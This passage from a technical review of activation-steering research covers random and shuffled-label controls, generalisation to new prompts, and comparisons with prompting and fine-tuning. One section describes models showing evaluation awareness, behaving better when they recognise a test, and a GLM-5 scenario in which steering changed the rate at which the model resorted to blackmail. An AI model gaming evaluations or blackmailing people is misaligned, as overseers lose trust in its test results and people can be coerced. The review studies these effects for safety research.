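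Their pilot study with a Gemma model shows why the reversed vector is useful. At one strength, steering towards social events lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and steering away from them lowered it by 13.9. The labelling model marked 22 of 30 stories as degenerate in one direction and 29 of 30 in the other. If the team had only tried steering away, they could have mistaken the broken stories for a success.

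Random steering can also do almost nothing. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. They usually choose a plane that contains a refusal direction, but as a control they tried planes defined by two random directions. Rotating within these planes had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, refusals changed erratically with the angle, and the replies were often incoherent or full of irrelevant material.

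The five quiet models are weaker evidence than they seem. A rotation changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane, and a random plane typically contains about 2% or 3% of the length of an activation with a few thousand numbers. Rotations in the random planes therefore probably changed the activations much less than rotations in the real one, and Vu and Nguyen didn't match them for how much they disrupted the model.

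Controls built from an unrelated concept can cause problems in safety tests. In these tests, a model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal vectors related to evaluation awareness and measured the effect on a range of alignment tests. The forum post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes this description.

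Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open model, using a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, one control vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness.

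The book vector's effect also reversed. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf made the model say it was in a test and avoid blackmail. So a reversible effect shows that direction matters, but not that the label is right. Smith gives no rates, so we can't tell how close the two effects were. The researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but they advise caution about safety claims based on steering.

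### SteerCheck's 960 controls

Luo and colleagues made the most thorough of these comparisons. They built a CAA vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 questions. Like Raj, they used three families of controls, with 320 vectors in each:

- random directions;
- random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations varied most;
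- vectors rebuilt from the same pairs after a virtual coin toss decided whether to swap the labels in each pair.

They adjusted the strength of every vector, including the real one, until its KL divergence over 16 tokens of unrelated text was between 0.09 and 0.11. They also preregistered the study, which means they set the rules for success before seeing the results those rules would apply to.

The real vector raised the score by 4.23. The table compares this with the controls and shows how closely the controls' directions resembled the real vector's.

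| Family | Controls that did at least as well | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Mixtures of main directions | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The adjusted p-values account for testing three families. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01, so the real vector beat two families and narrowly failed to beat the third.

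The random directions were nearly at right angles to the real vector because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given one. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Qwen3-14B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so the expected standard deviation is 0.014, which matches the measured value. Beating random directions therefore shows only that the vector does better than directions almost unrelated to it.

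These controls still raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect. A random direction is as likely to point towards the target as away from it, so directional effects should cancel out in the average. Most of the 1.12 probably comes from disturbing the model at all. When Luo and colleagues reversed the real vector, the score fell by 3.90, nearly as much as the 4.23 it had gained with the original vector. A disturbance that changes the score the same way whichever direction is used therefore explains little of the real vector's effect.

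The vector could partly represent the word "No", because in every pair used to build it, the answer that showed the desired behaviour began with "No" and the other began with "Yes". Some vectors similarly represent an answer's letter instead of its meaning. None of the three families can rule out this explanation. A vector for an unrelated concept, built from pairs with the same pattern of answers, would test it.

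### Why shuffled labels can rebuild the same vector

A vector made with randomly swapped labels can still point in the same direction as the real one. Suppose we have four pairs of texts, and in every pair the activation for the bridge text minus the activation for the other text is (3, 1). The real vector is the average, (3, 1). If the coin toss swaps only the last pair, its difference becomes (−3, −1) and the average becomes (1.5, 0.5). This vector is half as long but has the same direction, so the two become identical once we adjust them to be equally disruptive.

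If all four pairs agree perfectly, a shuffled vector always points in the same direction as the real vector, points in the opposite direction, or is zero. For example, it points in the opposite direction if the coin toss swaps three of the pairs.

Real pairs agree only partly. Luo and colleagues measure agreement as

A = (typical size of a pair's difference along the real vector) / (typical length of a pair's difference),

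where "typical" means the root mean square. A is approximately the standard deviation of the cosine between a shuffled vector and the real one. For the main experiment it is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Adding more pairs doesn't help much, because it shrinks the part along the real vector and the rest of the shuffled vector at the same rate. In simulations with 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

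Shuffled vectors tended to work better the more closely they resembled the real one. The rank correlation between a shuffled vector's effect and its cosine with the real vector was 0.94. The four that did at least as well as the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The next table groups some of the controls from all three families by cosine.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Average effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
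|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

This makes the shuffled-label comparison hard to interpret, but it is still valid, because if the labels carried no information, the real labelling would be one of many equally likely ones, and its vector would rarely be among the best. That holds even if some shuffled vectors resemble the real one.

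Because shuffled vectors can closely resemble the original, missing a p-value threshold of 0.01 is only weak evidence that the labels didn't matter. If the original vector represents resistance to sycophancy, a shuffled vector with a cosine of 0.9 to it would represent much the same thing and could by chance do slightly better on 128 questions. A few such vectors are enough to miss the threshold. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value, which takes no further runs of the model.

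They hadn't preregistered the cosine analysis, although they could reconstruct every control exactly from its recorded random seed. The table mixes families that differ in more than their cosines. It also covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the curve could look quite different for other behaviours, layers or models.

### What the failed gate means

The preregistered standard for success, which Luo and colleagues call the complete gate, was stricter than the comparison of averages. To test the questions where steering worked worst, it also required the vector to beat each family on its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions. The vector had to win all six comparisons to pass.

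The real vector's seventh-lowest effect was −1.5, so it pushed the model the wrong way by at least 1.5 on about 5% of the questions. It failed this check against all three families. The p-values imply that about 97% of the random directions did at least as well, perhaps because vectors with little effect also do little harm.

The failure means the study didn't establish the vector's specificity by its own standard. The vector may still have been better than the controls, since no random direction matched its average effect. Luo and colleagues also hadn't measured how often a vector whose effect was specific would fail the check on the worst questions.

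In a later preregistered experiment, they showed that passing the complete gate was possible. They steered two models towards continuing English text in French, with 512 test items and 999 controls in each family, and both models passed. A vector meant to make text less toxic passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. However, none of the three passes survived a check that allowed the odds of each labelling to be slightly uneven.

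The anti-sycophancy result looked weaker when vectors were built and tested on a new set of factual claims. None of three models passed the complete gate or became clearly more accurate.

### How many controls are enough?

A claim such as "better than 99% of random vectors" needs enough random vectors to support it. If the researcher tests B controls and k of them do at least as well as the real vector, the p-value is

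p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real vector, so p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), even if no control does as well. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The story experiment used only one random direction, which is too few to estimate a percentile. The experiment on reassigned answer letters used five random vectors, which were enough to estimate an average disturbance but couldn't give a p-value below 1/6.

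Testing several families of controls raises the number of controls needed in each. Luo and colleagues began with 100 per family, but correcting for three families multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, so the lowest corrected value they could get was 3/101, or about 0.03. With 299 controls per family the lowest is 3/300, or 0.01, and with the 320 they eventually used it is about 0.009.

These are minimums for a p-value, and estimating the percentile itself with confidence takes more controls. If none of 19 random vectors does as well as the real one, the true share of random vectors that would do as well could still be almost 15%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 controls, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, again with none doing as well as the real vector. More controls don't make up for having only a few test prompts, which leaves every vector's effect uncertain.

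### Different vectors, same behaviour

A vector could outperform every control and still not be the direction the model uses for the concept. In the toy example, suppose the later layers use only the first of an activation's two numbers. Steering with (3, 1), (3, 0) or (3, −5) then produces identical text, so we can't tell from the text which one is the bridge vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this idea to real models. For a small push, the change in the model's outputs is approximately αJv, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each number in the activation changes. If there is a vector w that J turns into zero, then

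J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv,

so v + w steers in the same way as v. Any multiple of w works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if several values of it fit all possible observations equally well.

The algebra is sound, but it is unclear whether real models have such a w. J differs from prompt to prompt, so w would have to be invisible on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath used activations on 200 prompts to estimate how much of the space is unused. But 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of a space with 2,048 or more dimensions would look unused even if the model used all of it.

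Their experiments suggest that the vectors are interchangeable but don't show it. They steered a Llama model and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality, then added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector. The classifiers' trait scores differed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. If the steering vectors were much longer than 1, though, adding the random vectors changed them only slightly.

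In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. In Qwen, this moved the model's raw next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as steering had. In a test across different kinds of prompts, some trait scores differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to noisy classifiers, which is possible, but a difference that large is poor evidence of equivalence.

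They also compared difference-in-means vectors with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet both produced similar trait scores. This would be stronger evidence if each vector clearly had a large effect compared with no steering, because two vectors that do almost nothing would also produce similar scores.

SteerCheck offers better evidence that quite different vectors can have the same effect. Luo and colleagues estimated the direction that raised the anti-sycophancy score fastest for a small push, and found that it had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the real vector. They built artificial vectors that had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with this direction. At the same KL divergence, these raised the score by 4.27, compared with 4.23 for the real vector.

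An operator who only wants less flattery needn't worry that another vector might steer equally well, but a researcher who wants to know how the model represents a concept also has to test the vector as a detector. In the toy example, (3, −5) steers as well as (3, 1) but fails as a detector, because it gives one bridge text a score of 0 and one of the other texts a score of 6. However, (3, 0) separates the two groups perfectly, as (3, 1) does, and the researcher can't distinguish those two vectors by steering or detection.

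## Does the effect hold on new prompts, once the settings are fixed?

Even when a vector outperforms every matched control, part of its score may be due to luck. A researcher who tries many combinations of layer and strength and reports the best score on the same prompts will usually report a number that is too high, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Three sets of prompts

Suppose a team tries 14 strengths, and all 14 would score exactly 0.50 if the team had unlimited prompts. With the prompts it has, each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 14 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.70 standard deviations above the mean, so the team should expect its best score to be about

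0.50 + 1.70 × 0.10 = 0.67.

The winning strength is no better than the other 13, and its expected score on new prompts is 0.50.

The inflation is often smaller in practice. Similar strengths tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so their errors aren't independent. Luck also matters less if one strength really is much better than the rest. Using more prompts reduces the inflation too, and four times as many would halve the errors and bring the expected best score down to about 0.59.

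The standard remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets. The team builds the vector from the first, chooses the layer and strength on the second (the validation set), and uses the third only once the vector, layer and strength are final. If a poor result on the third set leads the team to try another layer, that set has become a second validation set, and the team needs new prompts for the final test.

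A random split is also a weak test of whether the effect holds on new prompts if prompts in one set are near-copies of prompts in the other. In a popular dataset about corrigibility, many of the questions are slight rewordings of one another, all about whether the model would accept a change to its goals. A vector that works on one of these will probably work on the others.

### What can be new about a prompt

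Suppose the team built its Forth Bridge vector from questions about holidays. A "new" prompt could differ from these in several ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Another question about holidays |
| The topic | A request for a cover letter |
| The language | A question about holidays in Korean |
| The instructions around it | A system prompt that limits the assistant to cooking |
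| The form of the answer | An essay instead of a choice between two options |
| The model | A bridge vector built in the same way for another model |

A random split tests only the first of these. Success there doesn't guarantee success further down the table. Yang and colleagues, for example, found larger losses of relevance outside English. The last row is a different kind of test. Each model has its own activations, so researchers normally have to build a new vector, and they are then testing the method rather than the original vector.

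### Answers that move the wrong way

Early studies of CAA mostly reported averages over many questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined the effect on each question. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to its own power. They built each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining 50%.

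For every test question, they measured m, the log-probability of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the other answer, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability. Here are two invented questions, with three strengths to keep the arithmetic short:

| | m at −1 | m at 0 | m at 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
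| Question 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The average slope is 0.5, so steering seems to work, but steering makes the model less likely to give the desired answer to the second question. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Random sampling can't explain this, because m is the same every time.

This is partly due to the position of the desired answer. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.3 because of its meaning, and also shifts m by 1.0 in favour of whichever answer is labelled A. Then m rises by 1.3 when the desired answer is A and falls by 0.7 when it is B. If each case makes up half of the questions, the average effect is 0.3, even though m falls on half of them.

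Tan and colleagues balanced the letters A and B when they built their vectors, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" where the answers used those words. Steerability still depended on which letter and which word went with the desired answer. One corrigibility dataset was easier to steer when the desired answer was B, and a self-awareness dataset was easier to steer when it was A. These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Balancing the letters therefore keeps this bias out of the average but not out of individual answers, so researchers should report the effect separately for each position.

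Researchers should also publish the whole distribution of effects. One vector might raise m by 0.3 on every question, and another might raise it by 1.6 on half of them and lower it by 1.0 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.3, but an operator would much prefer the first. The share of answers that move the wrong way is a useful start, though it counts a fall of 0.01 the same as a fall of 5. Adding the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles would show how bad the bad cases are.

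### Do better examples help?

A natural response is to write better prompts for building the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds, covering every combination of one or more of three ingredients: the answer letter, which standard CAA prompts include, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They built vectors for 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions each, and tested them at a strength of 1 on 500 others. The test questions all had the same plain format, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a vector works with a new format.

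All seven kinds of prompt had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. Depending on the kind of prompt, 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way. The dataset mattered more, with that share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts often pointed in different directions (their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), but a dataset that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up, also concludes that changing the prompts doesn't solve the problem.

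Braun and colleagues did find a warning sign that researchers can check before they steer anything. Steering had larger effects, and moved fewer answers the wrong way, when the activation differences of the individual pairs pointed in similar directions. This makes sense, since an average of differences that point all over the place may not describe any of them. A related measure worked too. It divides the distance between the two group means, measured along the steering vector, by the typical spread within each group:

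d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| / spread.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found a correlation of only −0.05 between the distance separating the two sets of examples and how strongly the steered replies showed the behaviour. But they didn't divide that distance by the spread within each set. Two groups whose means are 4 apart with a spread of 4 (d′ = 1) overlap much more than two whose means are 2 apart with a spread of 0.5 (d′ = 4). They also scored free writing instead of two-option answers. Both results could be right. If so, distance alone is a poor guide and agreement between pairs is a better one, at least for two-option questions.

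### New instructions, formats and languages

Tan and colleagues also varied the prompts by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either as the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. In the hardest cases, they built the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user's message that discouraged it, or the reverse.

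Datasets that were easy to steer under ordinary conditions mostly stayed easy to steer when the conditions changed. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A rank correlation would still be 1 if every effect fell by half, and the effects did fall on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both conditions. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

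In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a steering strength on separate calibration questions, then kept it fixed while they changed the prompts. Refusal was the only behaviour they tested under every condition. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer with a CAA vector, and the unsteered probability on ordinary prompts.

| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
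|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no steering | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary prompt, steering | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Prompt presents the question as an official evaluation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Prompt adds a rule, such as always siding with humans | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Options labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Question in Chinese | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
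| Question in Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

In a further test, they built the vector from only a tenth of the usual examples, which made little difference.

Base64 is an encoding that turns text into an unreadable-looking string of letters, digits and symbols. All four models scored close to 0.5 with it, about what they would get by guessing, so it seems more likely that they couldn't read the question than that the steering failed.

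The benchmark's measure of robustness makes the problem worse. It divides the steered score under each changed condition by the steered score on ordinary prompts, and requires the lowest ratio to be at least 0.80. Of eight combinations of model and method (CAA or ITI), only CAA in Gemma passed. Its Base64 score was 0.48, which is 83% of its score of 0.58 on ordinary prompts. The larger Llama model had the same Base64 score, but that was only 64% of its 0.75 on ordinary prompts. Any method that scores 0.625 or less on ordinary prompts could pass the Base64 test by guessing. So Gemma seems to have passed because its steered score on ordinary prompts was low.

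A fairer measure would compare the steered and unsteered models under every condition. When the prompt mentioned an official evaluation, the steered 13B model's score rose to 0.86, but the unsteered model's score may have risen just as much. Ding and colleagues don't report unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so we can't tell how much of the vector's effect remained.

The paper's two other tests are easier to interpret. None of the eight combinations met the criteria for steering on ordinary prompts, which included a score of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15. CAA lowered the average score on four capability benchmarks by at most 2 points in every model, whereas ITI lowered it by 5 to 11 points. The paper also covers hallucination, but its results on ordinary prompts for the smaller Llama model are identical to those for corrigibility in every row, probably because of a copying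 error.

### New models

Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Results from one model can therefore help in choosing which behaviours to attempt in a new one, though a method may still fail in some models.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other methods on many more models than their inventors had:

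- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) on prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding it to the activation should make the model perform the task without seeing any examples.
- A task vector is a whole activation copied from a prompt with examples. It replaces the model's own activation.
- DoLa uses no vector. It compares the model's final predictions with predictions read out from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability rose in between.

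The tests of the two kinds of vector covered up to 36 models and 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or the capitals of countries. The baseline was the model's accuracy when shown five examples. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which each kind of vector recovered more than a given fraction of that accuracy.

| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% |
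| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% |

Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best function vector across every layer, eight strengths and eight choices for the number of attention heads, or 2,048 combinations in a model with 32 layers. They scored them on the same 50 word pairs they used for the final result, so the 52% is optimistic. The failures are more convincing, since about a quarter of the combinations didn't recover half of the accuracy even with that advantage.

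DoLa raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in a Llama 1 model, the family that its inventors had used. Of nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even with the best settings found. DoLa is a different method from CAA, so these results don't measure how often CAA fails in a new model, but they do show that a method that works in one model family may not work in other models.

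The best settings may also depend on the behaviour and the amount of data. Bas and Novak found that as strength rose, replies showed more of a behaviour up to a peak, then less. The peak came at different strengths for different kinds of behaviour. For a "vegan" persona, the best strength was higher when they built the vector from more examples. A researcher who adds data to improve a vector may therefore have to choose the strength again, and then needs another set of unused prompts.

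### Fixing the settings before the test

Of these studies, Raj's November 2026 experiment most carefully separated choosing the settings from testing them. It covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. The procedure had four steps.

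1. Build a CAA vector at every layer, from 204 to 900 pairs of answers depending on the behaviour.
2. On separate validation questions, choose the layer where steering has the largest combined effect towards and away from the behaviour.
3. At that layer, try nine strengths from −2 to 2, and choose the one with the largest effect that doesn't exceed a limit on lost accuracy. The limit applies to MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text).
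4. Fix the layer and strength, and test both the behaviour and the three benchmarks on new questions. A failure never leads to a new choice.

Raj set the limit at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and applied it to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, so an estimated loss of 2 points could fail a 3-point limit. If no strength met the limit, the procedure kept the unsteered model. To pass the final test, a setting had to show an effect clearly above zero and again stay within the limit on all three benchmarks.

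The effect on behaviour held up very well. Across 109 distinct settings, the rank correlation between the validation and test effects was 0.945. That correlation would still be high if selection had inflated every validation effect by the same amount, but the average effects were also nearly equal. The probability of the intended answer moved by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. Trying dozens of settings therefore caused almost no selection bias, probably because the validation sets were fairly large and the differences between settings were real.

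Capabilities held up less well. Each limit applied to 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

| Limit | Combinations with any steering | Survived the final test | Share of those with steering | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. The settings that failed did not necessarily do damage, because a harmless vector could easily have failed the same test. Suppose steering turns 30 of 1,500 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones. By the formula for paired questions in the section on side effects, the confidence interval extends about 1 point on either side of the estimated change in accuracy. If the true loss is zero, the lower end will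 fall below −1 about half the time. With three independent benchmarks like this, the vector would pass all of them only about one time in eight.

Selection makes this worse, because some settings met the limit the first time only by luck. Raj also warns that the result for the 1-point limit may reflect small samples as well as real damage. The harmless vector in this example would almost always pass a 3-point limit, so the 11 settings that broke that limit probably lost some capability.

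The effects also depended on the vectors' directions. Raj compared the real vector in each setting with 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 random vectors that were equally disruptive on unrelated prompts, and 20 vectors computed from shuffled labels. No type of control had an average effect above 0.014 in any model. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of control effects in 96% of settings for the equal-length controls, 84% for the equally disruptive controls, and 72.5% for the shuffled-label controls. The last figure may be lowest because shuffled-label vectors can closely resemble the real one, as in SteerCheck.

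The limits prevented losses only on the benchmarks they covered. On GSM8K, the average loss was 10.24 points, but the test had only 64 questions. If steering broke 12 correct answers and fixed 6 wrong ones, the loss would be 9.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 22 to a gain of 3. So although 42 of the 56 intervals include zero, this is weak evidence that those settings were harmless. The average is stronger evidence of damage than most of the individual results, but all the results use the same 64 questions, so their errors aren't independent. Losses tended to be larger when the steering vector was longer relative to the activations.

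### From new questions to free writing

With the settings still fixed, Raj tested whether sycophancy vectors transfer between topics. Raj used vectors built from questions about language research to steer answers about politics, and vice versa. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and in 9 of them the interval excluded zero.

When a vector clearly worked on its own topic, the median effect on the other topic was 46.5% as large. The effects ranged widely, from about 70% as large in the wrong direction to more than two and a half times as large. The test was slightly easier than it sounds, because Raj had chosen the layers and strengths using questions on both topics.

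The hallucination vectors did better on new questions. On 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, seven of eight effects went in the intended direction, and all seven intervals excluded zero. But these questions had the same format as the originals. In free writing, an LLM judge rated replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, and the four models together averaged:

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
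|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The effect on sycophancy carried over to new prompts in both directions. Refusal fell when Raj steered away from it but didn't rise when he steered towards it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way he steered. Changing the questions affected the hallucination results much less than changing the form of the answer, and a researcher who tested only on TruthfulQA would have been too optimistic about steering.

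These averages leave out some of the worst replies. If a reply hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, Raj dropped that prompt's replies from all three conditions before judging. All 12 cases came from Llama 3.1, with 7 of its 24 prompts dropped when steering away from refusal and 5 of 24 when steering towards hallucination. Dropping them means all three conditions are compared on the same prompts, but it hides failures a user would notice. Raj also didn't check the judge against human raters.

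### What to resample

How we compute the confidence interval around an average depends on what we want to generalise to. Resampling prompts is enough if we want to generalise to new prompts for the same behaviours, but we also need to resample behaviours if we want to generalise to new ones, as Yang and colleagues did with concepts.

Suppose a study covers C behaviours with P prompts each. The true average effect varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of s, and individual prompts vary around their behaviour's average with a standard deviation of t. The standard error of the overall average is

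√(s²/C + t²/(CP)).

Suppose we test 7 behaviours with 300 prompts each, and the standard deviation is s = 0.10 between behaviours and t = 0.30 between prompts within a behaviour. The 95% interval is then about ±0.075. If we resample only the prompts, we leave out the variation between behaviours and get about ±0.013, which is nearly six times too narrow for a claim about steering in general. Adding prompts barely narrows the 95% interval, because it reduces only the error from sampling prompts.

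The same applies to models and settings. Raj gives an average effect of 0.124 across 109 settings, with an interval of 0.105 to 0.144. But these settings come from only 28 combinations of model and behaviour, and many differ only in strength. If the interval treats them as 109 independent results, it is too narrow. Resampling the seven behaviours would reflect the uncertainty better, but the result would still be rough because a typical resample would contain only four or five different behaviours.

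## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning?

Raj's average effect of 0.124, like most of the effects described so far, is a change from the same model without steering. That comparison shows whether a vector does anything. To decide whether the vector is worth using, an operator also needs to compare it with asking for the behaviour in a prompt or training the model to show it.

The unsteered model is an especially weak baseline when the prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tested whether models would follow formatting rules, such as writing only in lower case, that the prompt didn't mention. Without steering, Phi-3 mini complied 11.9% of the time. An earlier steering method raised this to 30.1%, but stating the rule in the prompt raised it to 72.5%.

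### The AxBench ranking

AxBench (Wu et al., January 2025) was the first large comparison of steering with both prompting and fine-tuning. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts that asked for it. GPT-4o-mini also wrote 72 example replies containing the concept, which the team used to build the steering vectors and fine-tune the models.

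The team tuned the strength of each steering method for every concept before the final test. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to adjust, so each got a single attempt, which gave steering a slight advantage. The table shows the average combined score, out of 2, for concept, relevance and fluency. The last column shows how often each method, used as a detector, ranked a text with the concept above one without it.

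| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 93% |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 94% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 94% |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 70% |
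| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 92% |

Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes entirely from the larger model, which is better at following instructions. Both models date from 2024, so prompting may be even harder to beat in newer ones.

Whether steering lost to fine-tuning in AxBench depends partly on whether we classify LoReFT as steering. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and trains a small change to the activations, using several directions instead of one. Wu and colleagues call this fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues call it activation steering. If we count it as steering, the best steering method in AxBench beat LoRA in both models.

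The last two rows show again that good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. Wu and colleagues first used the SAE feature whose published label was the concept. Switching to the feature that best separated training examples with the concept from those without it raised detection from 70% to 92%, but the steering score fell slightly.

Wu and colleagues concede that the automatic feature descriptions used as concepts often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract ideas, which accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that many of the concepts are very fine-grained and that the requests are a general sample, not designed to test the concept in question. For example, a request for a pasta recipe is poorly suited to testing whether a model can write about rental equipment.

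### Did Wu and colleagues steer with the wrong features?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that SAEs did badly at steering because many of the features were unsuitable. Some features mainly respond to a pattern in the text the model reads, while others mainly affect what it writes. A label based on the texts that activate a feature doesn't show which kind the feature is.

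Their test, the output score, takes one pass through the model. They list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most strongly when they convert it straight into token scores. They then give the model the words "In my experience," with the feature turned up high, and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the model has V possible tokens, they calculate

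(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. A token that comes first with a probability of 0.8 therefore gives a score of about 0.8.

One feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair. A feature that responded to the word "primary" had a score of almost zero. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school".

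Arad and colleagues then reran the SAE part of AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter model, with and without the features that had low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in the rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
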